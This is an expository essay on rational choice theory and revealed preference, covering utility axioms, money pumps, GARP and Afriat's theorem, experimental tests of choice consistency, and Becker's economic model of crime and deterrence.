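# Rational choice theory and what people's choices reveal about their values

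## What rational choice theory assumes

Rational choice theory is a family of models in which people choose the option they most prefer from those available. Economists use it to explain what people buy and how long they work, political scientists apply it to voting and legislation, and philosophers use it to ask what choosing well involves. Its core, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rational choice theory* (1998), is the effort to explain, and sometimes to justify, the collective results of individuals acting on their own motives. If people choose what they most prefer, an observer can infer their preferences from their choices, and from those preferences perhaps what they value. Much of economics, some moral theories, and many methods of training AI systems on human judgements rely on that inference.

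The theory's central term, "utility", has changed its meaning. Economists once largely agreed that people act in pursuit of pleasure, and they used "utility" to mean the amount of pleasure an option would bring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* credits the economist Vilfredo Pareto with ending this. He argued in the early 1900s that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should study only the order in which people rank things. Preference then became the basic notion, and utility became a way of representing preferences with numbers.

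### Ranking the options

Rational choice theory assumes that a person's ranking of options is complete and transitive. Ana, for example, eats lunch in a canteen that serves curry, soup and salad, and she ranks curry above soup and soup above salad. Her ranking is complete if, for any two dishes, she either ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them, meaning that she ranks each at least as high as the other. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks one dish at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she also ranks the first at least as high as the third.

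Completeness and transitivity are enough to give each dish a numerical score. A dish's score is the number of dishes, itself included, that Ana ranks no higher than it, so salad gets 1, soup 2 and curry 3. This method works for any finite menu. If Ana ranks x at least as high as y, then by transitivity every dish that counts towards y's score also counts towards x's, so x scores at least as much. If she ranks x strictly above y, x also counts towards its own score but not towards y's, so x scores more. Completeness ensures that she ranks every pair of dishes, so no two dishes have scores without a ranking between them. A rule that gives preferred options higher numbers is called a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the theorem that, over a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and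 transitive.

The numbers represent only the order of Ana's preferences. Scores of 1, 2 and 300 would represent them just as well as 1, 2 and 3, so it is not yet meaningful to ask whether she prefers curry to soup by a lot or a little. Averaging the scores is not meaningful either, because the result depends on which numbers we choose. An even chance of options scored 2 and 4 has an average score of 3, while an even chance of options scored 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Raising the top score from 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is now higher than the first's.

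Both conditions have critics. Critics of completeness point out that a person who can easily compare three lunch dishes may have no answer when asked to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. An old objection to transitivity involves a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may well be indifferent between every adjacent pair and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last, which transitivity rules out.

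The philosopher Larry Temkin describes another case, in which a buyer compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty. The buyer might then prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. John Broome replies that if the context changes what the buyer would be getting, the description of the option should include it, and if not, the ranking should stay the same. But if people can redescribe options at will, they can explain away every apparent violation, and the theory rules out nothing. To limit redescription, Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. This limit is sensible, but applying it requires a judgement about which differences a person may reasonably care about, and consistency alone cannot settle that.

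### The money pump

The best-known defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose Ana prefers curry to soup, soup to salad, and salad to curry. She has curry. A trader offers her salad for the curry, then soup for the salad, and she accepts both trades. The trader then offers the curry back for the soup plus ten cents. If she prefers curry to soup at all, some small fee is worth paying, so she pays. She now has the lunch she started with and ten cents less, and the trader can repeat the same trades.

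Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that Ana can foresee this. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last one. She would pay ten cents for the curry at the end, so taking the soup means ending up with curry and ten cents less, and she prefers salad to that. She therefore makes the first trade, refuses the second and eats her salad, having paid nothing.

Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks the standard pump and rearranges the offers. The trader first asks Ana for ten cents to keep her curry and leave. If she refuses, the trader offers soup for the curry, and if she refuses that too, salad for the curry. She would accept the salad at the last offer. Knowing this, she would accept the soup at the second, since she prefers soup to salad. So at the start she is choosing between soup and curry less ten cents, and she pays. Her foresight thus leads her to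 pay for curry she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

Ana could also avoid the pump by planning to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson argues that the problems with this policy become apparent once someone spells it out in detail. The argument also assumes that there is a fee small enough for each preferred swap to be worth paying it. If we grant those assumptions, the pump gives us a fairly strong reason to think cyclic preferences are a defect in the person who has them, but no reason to think that people lack them.

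### Risk and time

Most choices have uncertain results, and for these the theory needs more than a ranking. Suppose the canteen also serves a covered dish that holds either curry or salad, and we vary the chance of curry until Ana is indifferent between the covered dish and the soup. If that happens at even odds, soup is halfway between salad and curry on her scale. With salad at 0 and curry at 2, soup is 1. If it happens at a 90% chance of curry, soup is 1.8, nearly as good as curry.

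This procedure assumes that Ana ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the covered dish holds curry with probability 0.7 and salad with probability 0.3, its expected utility is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4. Soup has a utility of 1, so she should take the covered dish.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified ranking gambles by that average, rather than by their worst outcome, say, by deriving the rule from conditions on preference. They added two conditions, continuity and independence, to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked in order, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that if Ana ranks A at least as high as B, she ranks a gamble giving A with some probability and C otherwise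 at least as high as the same gamble with B in place of A, whatever C is. If she prefers curry to soup, she should prefer a 30% chance of curry with salad otherwise to a 30% chance of soup with salad otherwise, because the chance of salad is the same in both gambles and should make no difference.

According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a person's preferences over gambles meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles as the person does. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. Ana's 0, 1 and 2 could equally be 10, 15 and 20. The gap between curry and soup equals the gap between soup and salad on both scales, but calling curry "twice as good" as soup is meaningless on either. The numbers also can't be used to compare people. A colleague could have exactly the same preferences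 as Ana, including over gambles, and still enjoy every dish far more than she does.

Continuity can look absurd when one outcome is death, because many people deny that they would accept any risk of dying for ten dollars. Yet the same people would presumably take the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. People violate independence more systematically, most famously in pairs of lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953.

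In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to choices where people don't know the odds and must rely on their own estimates. He used a longer list of axioms to derive both a utility function and a probability function, which represents the person's beliefs. For example, if Ana can win the same prize by betting that a covered canteen dish is curry or by betting that it is salad, her choice indicates which she thinks is more likely. This inference depends on the axioms. If someone doesn't satisfy them, the same bets may not yield any single set of beliefs and desires.

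To compare outcomes at different times, the theory usually adds the assumption of constant discounting, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1937. Each period of delay multiplies an outcome's utility by the same factor, between 0 and 1. Suppose Ana's factor is 0.9 per day. The canteen has only salad this week, and she has a voucher for either soup today or curry later. Curry in three days is worth 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46, so she waits. Curry in seven days is worth about 0.96, so she takes the soup. If the choice were instead between soup in 30 days and curry in 33, both utilities in the three-day comparison would be multiplied by 0.9³⁰, and her ranking would stay the same. Under a constant factor, only the gap between the dates matters, so a plan that looks best today still looks best when the day comes. None of the four axioms implies this, and people often reverse such plans.

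### Selfishness, and the thin and thick theories

Nothing so far implies that Ana is selfish. She might rank curry first because the canteen gives the proceeds to a shelter. The philosopher Hausman (2023) writes in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that the axioms "say nothing substantive about what sorts of things people prefer", and that people who consistently sought their own suffering could satisfy them. A person may want one party to win the Senate while being quite sure that the result will not affect her own interests. Hausman also warns that the phrase "maximising utility" is easy to misread. It means only choosing the option one ranks highest among those one thinks are available, not pursuing or storing up a special good called utility.

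In practice, economists assume more than consistency. Hausman counts five conditions. Besides being complete and transitive, a person's preferences must not change with the context or the other options, must stay stable over the period under study, and must determine what she chooses among the available options she knows about. Textbooks usually leave the last three unstated, but inferring values from behaviour depends heavily on them. If Ana's ranking of soup and salad flipped whenever curry ran out, her choices on Monday would be a poor guide to her choices on Tuesday.

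Writers often call a model thin or thick depending on how much it assumes. The thin theory assumes only consistent preferences and a set of feasible options. *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin, 1991) reviews the social theorist Jon Elster's version of the distinction, in which the broad theory also covers whether the beliefs and preferences are themselves rational. The political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, whose reading of the field Johnson (1996) disputes, drew the line slightly differently, using "thick" for accounts that specify people's interests and goals. In its most familiar thick form, the theory assumes that people pursue their own material interest on the basis of correct beliefs.

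Much confusion comes from switching between the thick and thin theories. Evidence that people give to strangers counts against the thick theory, which assumes self-interest, but not against the thin one. The thin theory is hard to refute partly because it predicts so little; a single lunch choice, for example, cannot refute it. What an observer can learn from choices also depends on the theory. An observer who assumes only the thin theory can, in principle, find out from Ana's choices that she cares about the shelter. One who assumes self-interest has already decided what she cares about, and will attribute her choice of curry to taste.

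### Three senses of preference

So far, "preference" has meant a person's ranking of one option above another, with no account of what in the person the ranking describes. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes the everyday uses of the word, three of which matter here.

Preference can mean liking, as when a dog prefers ground beef to dry food because it enjoys the beef more. It can also mean an overall judgement, which ranks options by everything the person thinks relevant. Or it can mean a disposition to choose, as when a waiter asks which dish a customer would prefer only to find out what to bring. If the canteen added a lamb stew to its menu, Ana would enjoy it more than anything else there, but she would take the curry because she has given up meat on principle. She would prefer the stew in the sense of liking it more, but the curry in the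 other two senses.

People's choices can also differ from their judgements, most simply when they hold a false belief. Guala, in *Preferences*, imagines two men who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. They behave the same way but have opposite preferences, so an observer can't infer either man's preference from his choice without knowing what he believes. Guala concludes that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that different internal processes can produce them, in a committee as well as in a person.

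Hausman holds that economists do, and should, mean overall judgements by "preferences". The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends the choice-based reading against him. She argues that if we describe Tony as choosing from the restaurants he believes to be open, his choice matches his preference again. Hausman replies that an observer can then no longer tell from Tony's behaviour what he was choosing between. That seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who adopted the choice-based reading to avoid talking about minds, though Thoma does not say that this is her reason.

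How strong the axioms are also depends on which sense of "preference" one uses. If a preference is a disposition to choose, completeness is almost guaranteed, because a person who faces two options must end up doing something. If it is a judgement about which option is better, she may not have made one. She can also choose against her preferences if they are judgements, since she can fail to choose what she judges best, but not if her preferences simply are her choices.

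### Noisy choice

Even with her ranking settled, Ana will not take the curry every day, and a theory on which she always picks the top option is refuted the first time she takes soup. Modellers who work with real data therefore make choice a matter of probability. The most common device is the softmax choice rule, also called logit or Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility times a scale β:

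P(x) = exp(β·u(x)) / [sum of exp(β·u(y)) over all options y]

With only two options the rule reduces to

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(u(x) − u(y))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 published a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Developers who train language models on people's comparisons of two answers commonly use the same formula.

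If curry has a utility of 2 and soup has a utility of 1, Ana chooses curry with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, at β = 1. This rises to 95% at β = 3. At β = 0 the probability is 50%, and as β grows her choices approach those of a perfectly consistent chooser. For a given β, the probability depends only on the difference between the utilities, so errors are common when two dishes are close in utility and rare when they are far apart.

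The rule is known to handle near-duplicates badly, because the ratio between the probabilities of any two options never depends on what else is on offer. If a second, identical pot of soup is added when β = 1, Ana's predicted share of curry lunches falls from 73% to 58%, although nothing she cares about has changed.

The randomness can also be explained in more than one way. Ana may sometimes choose the soup by mistake, even though she judges the curry better. Or her utilities may shift a little from day to day, with the weather or what she had for dinner, in ways the observer does not see, so that she always gets what she wants. If those shifts follow a particular bell-like distribution, the same formula results. The observer also can't separate β from the scale of the utilities using choices alone, because the two enter the formula only as a product. Someone who cares a good deal about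 lunch but chooses carelessly can produce the same record as someone who barely cares but chooses attentively.

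## The view that choices reveal preferences

The softmax rule starts from Ana's utilities and predicts her lunches. Revealed preference theory works in the opposite direction, inferring what a person must have preferred from what she bought. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson showed how to define rational choice from observable data alone, without mentioning utility. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, she must not reveal the opposite preference between the same two baskets on another day.

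The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so it misses longer cycles, in which a shopper chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Hendrik Houthakker dealt with these in 1950 by extending the axiom to chains of comparisons. In 1967 Sidney Afriat gave conditions for a finite list of purchases, which is the only kind of record anyone has. Hal Varian refined Afriat's result in 1982 into the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which Harbaugh, Krause and Berry use in *GARP for Kids*, as do most other experimenters. Unlike Houthakker's axiom, GARP allows a shopper to be indifferent between baskets that cost the same.

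### GARP and a shopper who breaks it

Suppose we watch a shopper on several trips. On trip i she faces the list of prices pᵢ and buys the basket xᵢ, and pᵢ·x stands for the cost of any basket x at that day's prices. Her basket xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ if she could have afforded xⱼ that day:

pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ

The preference is strict if xⱼ would have cost less than she spent. We write xᵢ R xⱼ if a direct comparison, or a chain of them, leads from xᵢ to xⱼ. GARP is then the condition that

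if xᵢ R xⱼ, then pⱼ·xᵢ ≥ pⱼ·xⱼ

In words, if her purchases put xᵢ at least as high as xⱼ, she never buys xⱼ on a day when xᵢ is cheaper.

Suppose the shopper buys only rolls and coffees. On the first trip, a roll costs 1 and a coffee costs 2. She buys one roll and four coffees for 9, though four rolls and one coffee would have cost 6. She could have bought that roll-heavy basket and three more rolls with the change, so if more is better, she must strictly prefer the coffee-heavy basket. On the second trip, the prices are swapped. She buys four rolls and one coffee for 9, though one roll and four coffees would have cost 6. By the same reasoning, she must strictly prefer the roll-heavy basket. No utility function can give each basket a higher number than the other, so her two purchases violate GARP.

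A shopper either passes or fails GARP, whether she misses by a cent or by as much as this one does. Afriat proposed an efficiency index, often called the critical cost efficiency index, to measure how far a set of choices is from passing. The index treats a rejected basket as a real alternative only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent, that is, if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ e × pᵢ·xᵢ. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. For our shopper, the rejected basket counts on each trip when 6 ≤ 9e, or when e is at least two thirds. Above two thirds, both comparisons are strict and contradict each other. At exactly two thirds, each rejected basket costs the entire reduced budget, so she could be indifferent between the two baskets. Her index is therefore 2/3, or about 0.67.

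*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) interprets an index of 0.95 as equivalent to the consumer throwing away 5% of her budget. By the same measure, our shopper threw away a third of hers.

The index is lenient because breaking one link breaks the whole circle. If she had bought three rolls and two coffees on the second trip, for 8, the two rejected baskets would have cost 7/9 and 6/8 of what she spent. The index would be the larger fraction, 7/9. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can also be 1 even though GARP fails. This can happen when a comparison holds only because two baskets cost exactly the same, since the slightest cut in the budget removes the tie.

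Economists have proposed several rival measures. One is the largest share of a person's choices that pass GARP together, which is half for our shopper. Another is how much money a trader could make by using the person as a money pump. A trader could buy each of our shopper's baskets for 6 at the other trip's prices and sell it to her for 9, making 6 in total on the 18 she spends.

### Afriat's theorem

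GARP would be a minor consistency check if passing it did not guarantee anything. Afriat's theorem shows that it guarantees a great deal. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, state it as the equivalence of three conditions on a finite list of prices and purchases:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers Uᵢ and λᵢ > 0, one pair for each trip, such that Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) for every pair of trips i and j.
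3. There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function under which every basket she bought is at least as good as everything else she could have afforded.

"Concave" means roughly that the utility of a mixture of two baskets is at least the average of their utilities. In the second condition, Uᵢ is the utility of the basket bought on trip i, and λⱼ is the value of an extra unit of money on trip j. The utility of xᵢ can exceed that of xⱼ by at most the extra cost of xᵢ at trip j's prices, multiplied by λⱼ, because otherwise she should have bought xᵢ on trip j. For the shopper above, the two inequalities are U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

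The theorem lets us predict what the shopper will buy from her past purchases, assuming her choices are consistent, without any theory of what goes on in her head. Suppose she had bought three rolls and three coffees on both trips, for 9 each time. Now rolls and coffees cost 1 each and she has 6 to spend. She can afford three of each again, so whatever she buys is revealed to be at least as good as that. GARP then requires that her new basket would have cost at least 9 at the prices on each earlier trip. If she buys r rolls and c coffees, then r + c = 6, r + 2c ≥ 9 and 2r + c ≥ 9, and the only solution is three of each.

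### The case for using choices alone

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) is an uncompromising defence of this approach. The two Princeton economists were replying to colleagues who wanted to bring brain scans and psychological measurements into economics. Their central reason was that "Standard economics focuses on revealed preference because economic data come in this form" (quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, 2015). They argued that a doctor cannot find a person's degree of risk aversion by examining her body, because risk aversion in an economic model is a summary of how she chooses among gambles. In their view, economists need to decide between two models only if the models predict different choices, and they can then use choice data to do so.

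Noahpinion also notes that Gul and Pesendorfer accepted psychology as a source of ideas for economists' models. But they objected to using psychological findings to confirm or refute a model of choice, and to replacing preference with something like measured happiness as the standard of welfare.

The defence is persuasive as long as the aim is to predict purchases. Econlib (2006) grants that results in one field cannot contradict a field that studies something else, much as a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But it objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics separate by definition. That seems fair, since most economic models include assumptions about what people know and expect, and a psychologist can check those. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, goes further and argues that standard economics already relies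 on evidence other than choices, because parts of its content cannot be revealed by any choice procedure.

### Tests that a random chooser would fail

Experiments can test whether real people satisfy GARP, but the results mean little unless careless choices would fail. Two shopping trips are a poor test. Suppose our shopper had spent her 9 by picking a point at random on each budget line. The lines cross at three rolls and three coffees, and she violates GARP only if she lands on the coffee-heavy side of that point on the first trip and the roll-heavy side on the second. Each of those segments is a third of its line, so she would fail one time in nine and pass 89% of the time, even though her choices reflect no preferences.

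Household spending records can be an even weaker test. If a family's income grows so quickly that each year it can buy anything it could have bought the year before, no pattern of purchases can violate GARP. Crawford and Tian proved that, for a fixed number of choices, the share of possible behaviour that passes GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A violation requires spending to lean heavily towards the goods that are relatively cheap in one period, and random spending over many goods is nearly always too evenly spread for that. In simulations based on grocery prices in Denver, random choosers passed more than 95% of the time with 10 choices among 11 goods. Even with 50 choices, about 20 goods were enough to produce the same pass rate.

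Experimenters therefore tend to use two goods, many choices and large swings in price. The best-known study of this kind, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013), recruited 1,182 adults from a survey panel built to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices on a computer, each time clicking on a sloping line to divide points between two accounts. They knew that only one account would pay and that each was equally likely to be chosen. The slope varied at random and set the price of points in one account in terms of the other. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid €0.25 a point.

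The average efficiency index was 0.881, so the typical person wasted about 12% of the budget. People with more income or education scored higher, and older people scored about five percentage points lower than the young. Choi and colleagues then looked at household wealth, using the score of whoever managed the family's finances. In their main sample of 517 households, an index one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth among households with similar incomes, education and family structure. The figure stayed between 15% and 19% across their main estimates, and adding past income barely changed it. This is a correlation from a small sample with self-reported wealth, but it suggests that the index measures more than accidental errors with the mouse.

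Consistency also appears early in life. Harbaugh and colleagues gave 31 second graders, 42 sixth graders and 55 undergraduates 11 lists of bundles made up of bags of potato chips and boxes of juice. The participants circled the bundle they liked best on each list and took one of their choices home.

| Group | Average GARP violations | Efficiency index | No violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders (about 7) | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
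| Sixth graders (about 11) | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Random choice, weighted by what people picked | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

Even the seven-year-olds' choices were far from random, and the eleven-year-olds did as well as the students. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only a quarter of second graders can choose rationally, since more people in every group would have failed a harder test. Other experiments support this. When Reinhard Sippel gave 42 students ten budgets over eight goods, more than half violated GARP, but only 9% of participants did in a simpler experiment on sharing money with another person.

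If the index measures a general ability to choose well, people who score high in one setting should score high in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases, and they invited the same people to make 22 choices between risky accounts like those in the Dutch study. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. Simulated random choices scored much lower, with only 1.5% and 6.2% of scores above 0.9, respectively. But customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated, and three other measures of consistency gave the same result.

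The supermarket choices did worse on a second test, which compared each person's score with the scores from reshuffled versions of their own choices. By that standard, 77% of the customers behaved like approximate utility maximizers in the experiment, but only 23% did when shopping. Customers who met the standard in the experiment were no more likely than the others to meet it when shopping.

These results fit poorly with Choi and colleagues' interpretation of the index as a measure of a single decision-making ability. Some of the mismatch is probably measurement error. Chen and colleagues had to reconstruct budgets from monthly totals and average prices, and tastes seem to shift with the seasons. A customer's supermarket score in one pair of years correlated only weakly, at 0.11 to 0.19, with the same customer's score in another pair, so the score is unlikely to predict anything else. Among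 302 other customers who did several tasks in the same experimental format, the correlations were higher, at 0.25 to 0.41.

### The stricter test of expected utility

The choices in the Dutch study were gambles, but GARP treats the two accounts as ordinary goods, like rolls and coffees. A person who put every point into the first account, whatever the prices, would have an index of 1 because her choices maximize the utility function u(x₁, x₂) = x₁, but those choices would still be hard to defend. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) gives an example in which two outcomes are equally likely and a consumer pays 2 for one unit of money in the first outcome, when the same 2 would have bought two units in the second. She could have had the same chance of winning twice as much. Her choice still passes the test, because a single purchase can't violate GARP.

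Choi and colleagues measured how common this is. The accounts were equally likely to pay, so any allocation was the same gamble as its mirror image. The researchers therefore added the mirror image of every choice to each person's record and recalculated the index, and the average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

Expected utility theory demands more again. At equal odds, a person who is averse to risk and who divides her points between both accounts must choose so that

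u′(x₁) / u′(x₂) = p₁ / p₂

where u′ is the utility of a little more money. Because u′ falls as the payoff rises, she must put more points into the cheaper account. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2022), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, applied this theory to the Dutch data and to two similar American surveys. Of the 3,724 people in the three studies, five fitted it exactly. On average people put more into the dearer account in six to nine of their 25 choices. In an earlier draft, *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021), they reported that people with a perfect efficiency index did this about as often as everyone else.

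The figure of five in 3,724 counts only exact fits, which is a severe standard. Echenique and colleagues also measured how much error would reconcile each person's choices with expected utility. When they allowed people to misread prices by amounts that might plausibly go unnoticed, their statistical test rejected the theory for at most 30% of the Dutch sample, and for fewer of the Americans. This result depends heavily on how much misreading counts as plausible. Their error measure also has three interpretations that fit the data equally well. A person may have misjudged the odds, misread the prices, or had a utility function that varied from one choice to the next.

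Not knowing the odds seems to make little difference to how consistently people choose. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets. One asset paid with a known probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. Only 20 people passed GARP exactly, and none passed the test of expected utility with equal odds. The distributions of scores on both tests were nearly the same as in an otherwise identical experiment with known odds. However, allowing for aversion to unknown odds improved the fit for many people in the experiment with unknown odds, so the similar scores do not mean that people treated the two situations alike.

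### What a pass shows

Afriat's theorem establishes that some utility function fits a consistent record, but not which one, or that the person was pursuing it. For the shopper who bought three rolls and three coffees on both trips, one function that fits is the smaller of r and c, where r is the number of rolls and c the number of coffees. This describes someone who wants a roll with every coffee. Another function that fits is the smaller of r + 2c and 2r + c. If coffee now costs 3, a roll costs 1, and she has 12 to spend, she buys three of each again under the first function, but twelve rolls and no coffee under the second. More data would narrow the possibilities, but even a perfect record would not determine the scale of utility. The theorem also implies that if any increasing utility function fits the purchases, a concave one does too, so budget data of this kind can never show that a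 shopper dislikes mixtures.

People's choices can also be consistent for reasons that have little to do with the goods. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their chips and juice experiment on economics graduate students and faculty, to find out how well adults could do. Most took all chips or all juice, and explained afterwards that they knew this would satisfy GARP. They were mainly trying to avoid embarrassment, and only secondarily to get the snacks they liked, so their choices mainly revealed a concern for their reputation as economists.

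Simple rules can produce the same effect without any such motive. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may satisfy GARP by following a rule to avoid a complicated calculation, in which case the revealed ordering may not be the true one. Chen and colleagues found hints of this in their second experiment, where about a quarter of the participants split their budget near the middle whenever the two prices were similar. People who did so when choosing among gambles were more than twice as likely to do so when dividing money with a stranger.

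Gul and Pesendorfer could accept all of this, since they regard a utility function as a summary of choices and think there is no further fact about whether the person was pursuing it. But then revealed preference tells us much less about what people value than its name suggests. The difference between summarizing someone's choices and identifying their goal also matters wherever the fitted function is treated as a goal. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses Afriat's theorem to reconstruct an observed agent's utility function.

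### Choices and beliefs

Daniel Hausman's objection is that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believed.

The shopper who failed GARP is an example of this. Suppose she had misread the labels and thought that rolls and coffees cost 1.80 each on both trips. She would have expected either basket of five items to cost 9, which is what she paid, so the total at the till would not have revealed her mistake. Her two purchases are consistent at the prices she believed in, and she may not have minded which basket she got. An observer who knows only the true prices gives her an index of 0.67 and concludes that her preferences are contradictory.

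Thoma replies that we should describe the options as the chooser saw them. This reply has the same problem here as it did with Tony's pizzeria, because we cannot tell from the receipts that the shopper thought everything cost 1.80.

Experimenters can instead control what people believe. In the Dutch study, participants saw the prices as a line on the screen and the instructions gave the odds, which left much less room for false beliefs than there is in a supermarket. This answers the objection well in the laboratory, though participants can still misunderstand the instructions. It doesn't address purchases outside the laboratory, which are mostly what economists want to explain.

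The most ambitious reply is that choices can also reveal beliefs, as in Savage's theorem. But Savage's axioms imply that people maximize expected utility, and very few people in these experiments do so exactly. Once we allow for error, the three interpretations that Echenique and colleagues describe are possible again. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell whether a person misjudged the odds or wanted something different. Hausman's objection therefore holds when choices are the only evidence. It is separate from Amartya Sen's complaint that people sometimes act on commitments rather than preferences. Hausman's objection is compatible with the more modest view that choices are good evidence of preferences when we have independent reason to think the chooser understood the options.

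## Explaining crime, voting, cooperation and addiction as rational choice

Economists developed revealed preference theory for shopping, but some think the same reasoning explains most of what people do. Gary Becker spent his career applying it to racial discrimination, crime, schooling and marriage. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) called his approach "a method of analysis, not an assumption about particular motivations". Like the thin theory, it does not assume that people are selfish.

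A theory that allows any motive can explain any behaviour. If a man stops going to concerts, for example, an economist can say he no longer likes music. To rule out such explanations, Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, so that economists must explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices or incomes. Their "prices" include costs beyond the market price. Suppose a woman listens to more classical music every year. On their account, her taste for it has stayed the same, but listening has trained her to get more appreciation from each hour, so the cost of appreciation has fallen.

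Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove this assumption directly, and they ask readers to judge it by its results. That is fair, but a listener's skill at enjoying music is about as hard to observe as her taste for it, so the assumption is useful only if it leads to predictions about things we can observe. They offer some, for example that the habit of listening to music may grow more strongly in the young, who have more years left to use the skill.

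### Crime as a gamble

Becker began to think about crime in the 1960s, when he was running late to examine a student at Columbia University. He weighed the chance of a parking ticket and the size of the fine against the cost of using a parking lot, then parked illegally on the street and did not get a ticket.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats every offence this way. If an offence brings in Y, the probability of conviction is p, and the punishment is as bad as losing f, the expected utility of the offence is

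p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

In Becker's model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than the utility of using the same time and money in some other way. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker accepted that moral scruples keep many people from crimes that would be both profitable and safe.

Raising either p or f makes crime less attractive, and which deters more depends on people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a ticket costs $50 and one illegal parker in ten gets one, for an expected cost of $5. The city can double that expected cost by ticketing one in five or by raising the fine to $100. A driver who cares only about the average cost will respond equally to both. A driver who dislikes risk will find a 10% chance of losing $100 worse than a 20% chance of losing $50, so the higher fine deters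 her more. Only a driver who likes risk will respond more to the extra tickets. People with court experience commonly held that a higher chance of punishment deters more than a harsher punishment, and Becker concluded that if they were right, offenders must like risk.

Catching people is expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. The model therefore implies that if offenders were neutral or averse to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely. Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with low chances of conviction.

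Later research mostly supports the view that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed the economic literature and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive legal jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. In *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021) studied a large expansion of Denmark's DNA database and found that registering offenders cut their reoffending within a year by up to 42%. They estimated that a 1% higher probability of detection reduces crime by more than 2%.

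Severity can matter too, depending on the penalty. In July 2022 the Australian state of Queensland raised its speeding fines sharply. For drivers caught 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, it also raised the penalty points from one to three, and a driver who collects 12 points in three years can lose her licence. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, compared drivers caught by fixed cameras just before and just after the change. Reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%, where both fines and points rose, but barely changed where only the fine rose. The larger fine may explain part of the drop, because the fine in that band rose by more than in the neighbouring ones, from 183 to 431 Australian dollars. The change also led more owners to say that someone else had been driving when mobile cameras, which may photograph a car from behind, caught their cars at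 11 or 12 km/h over the limit.

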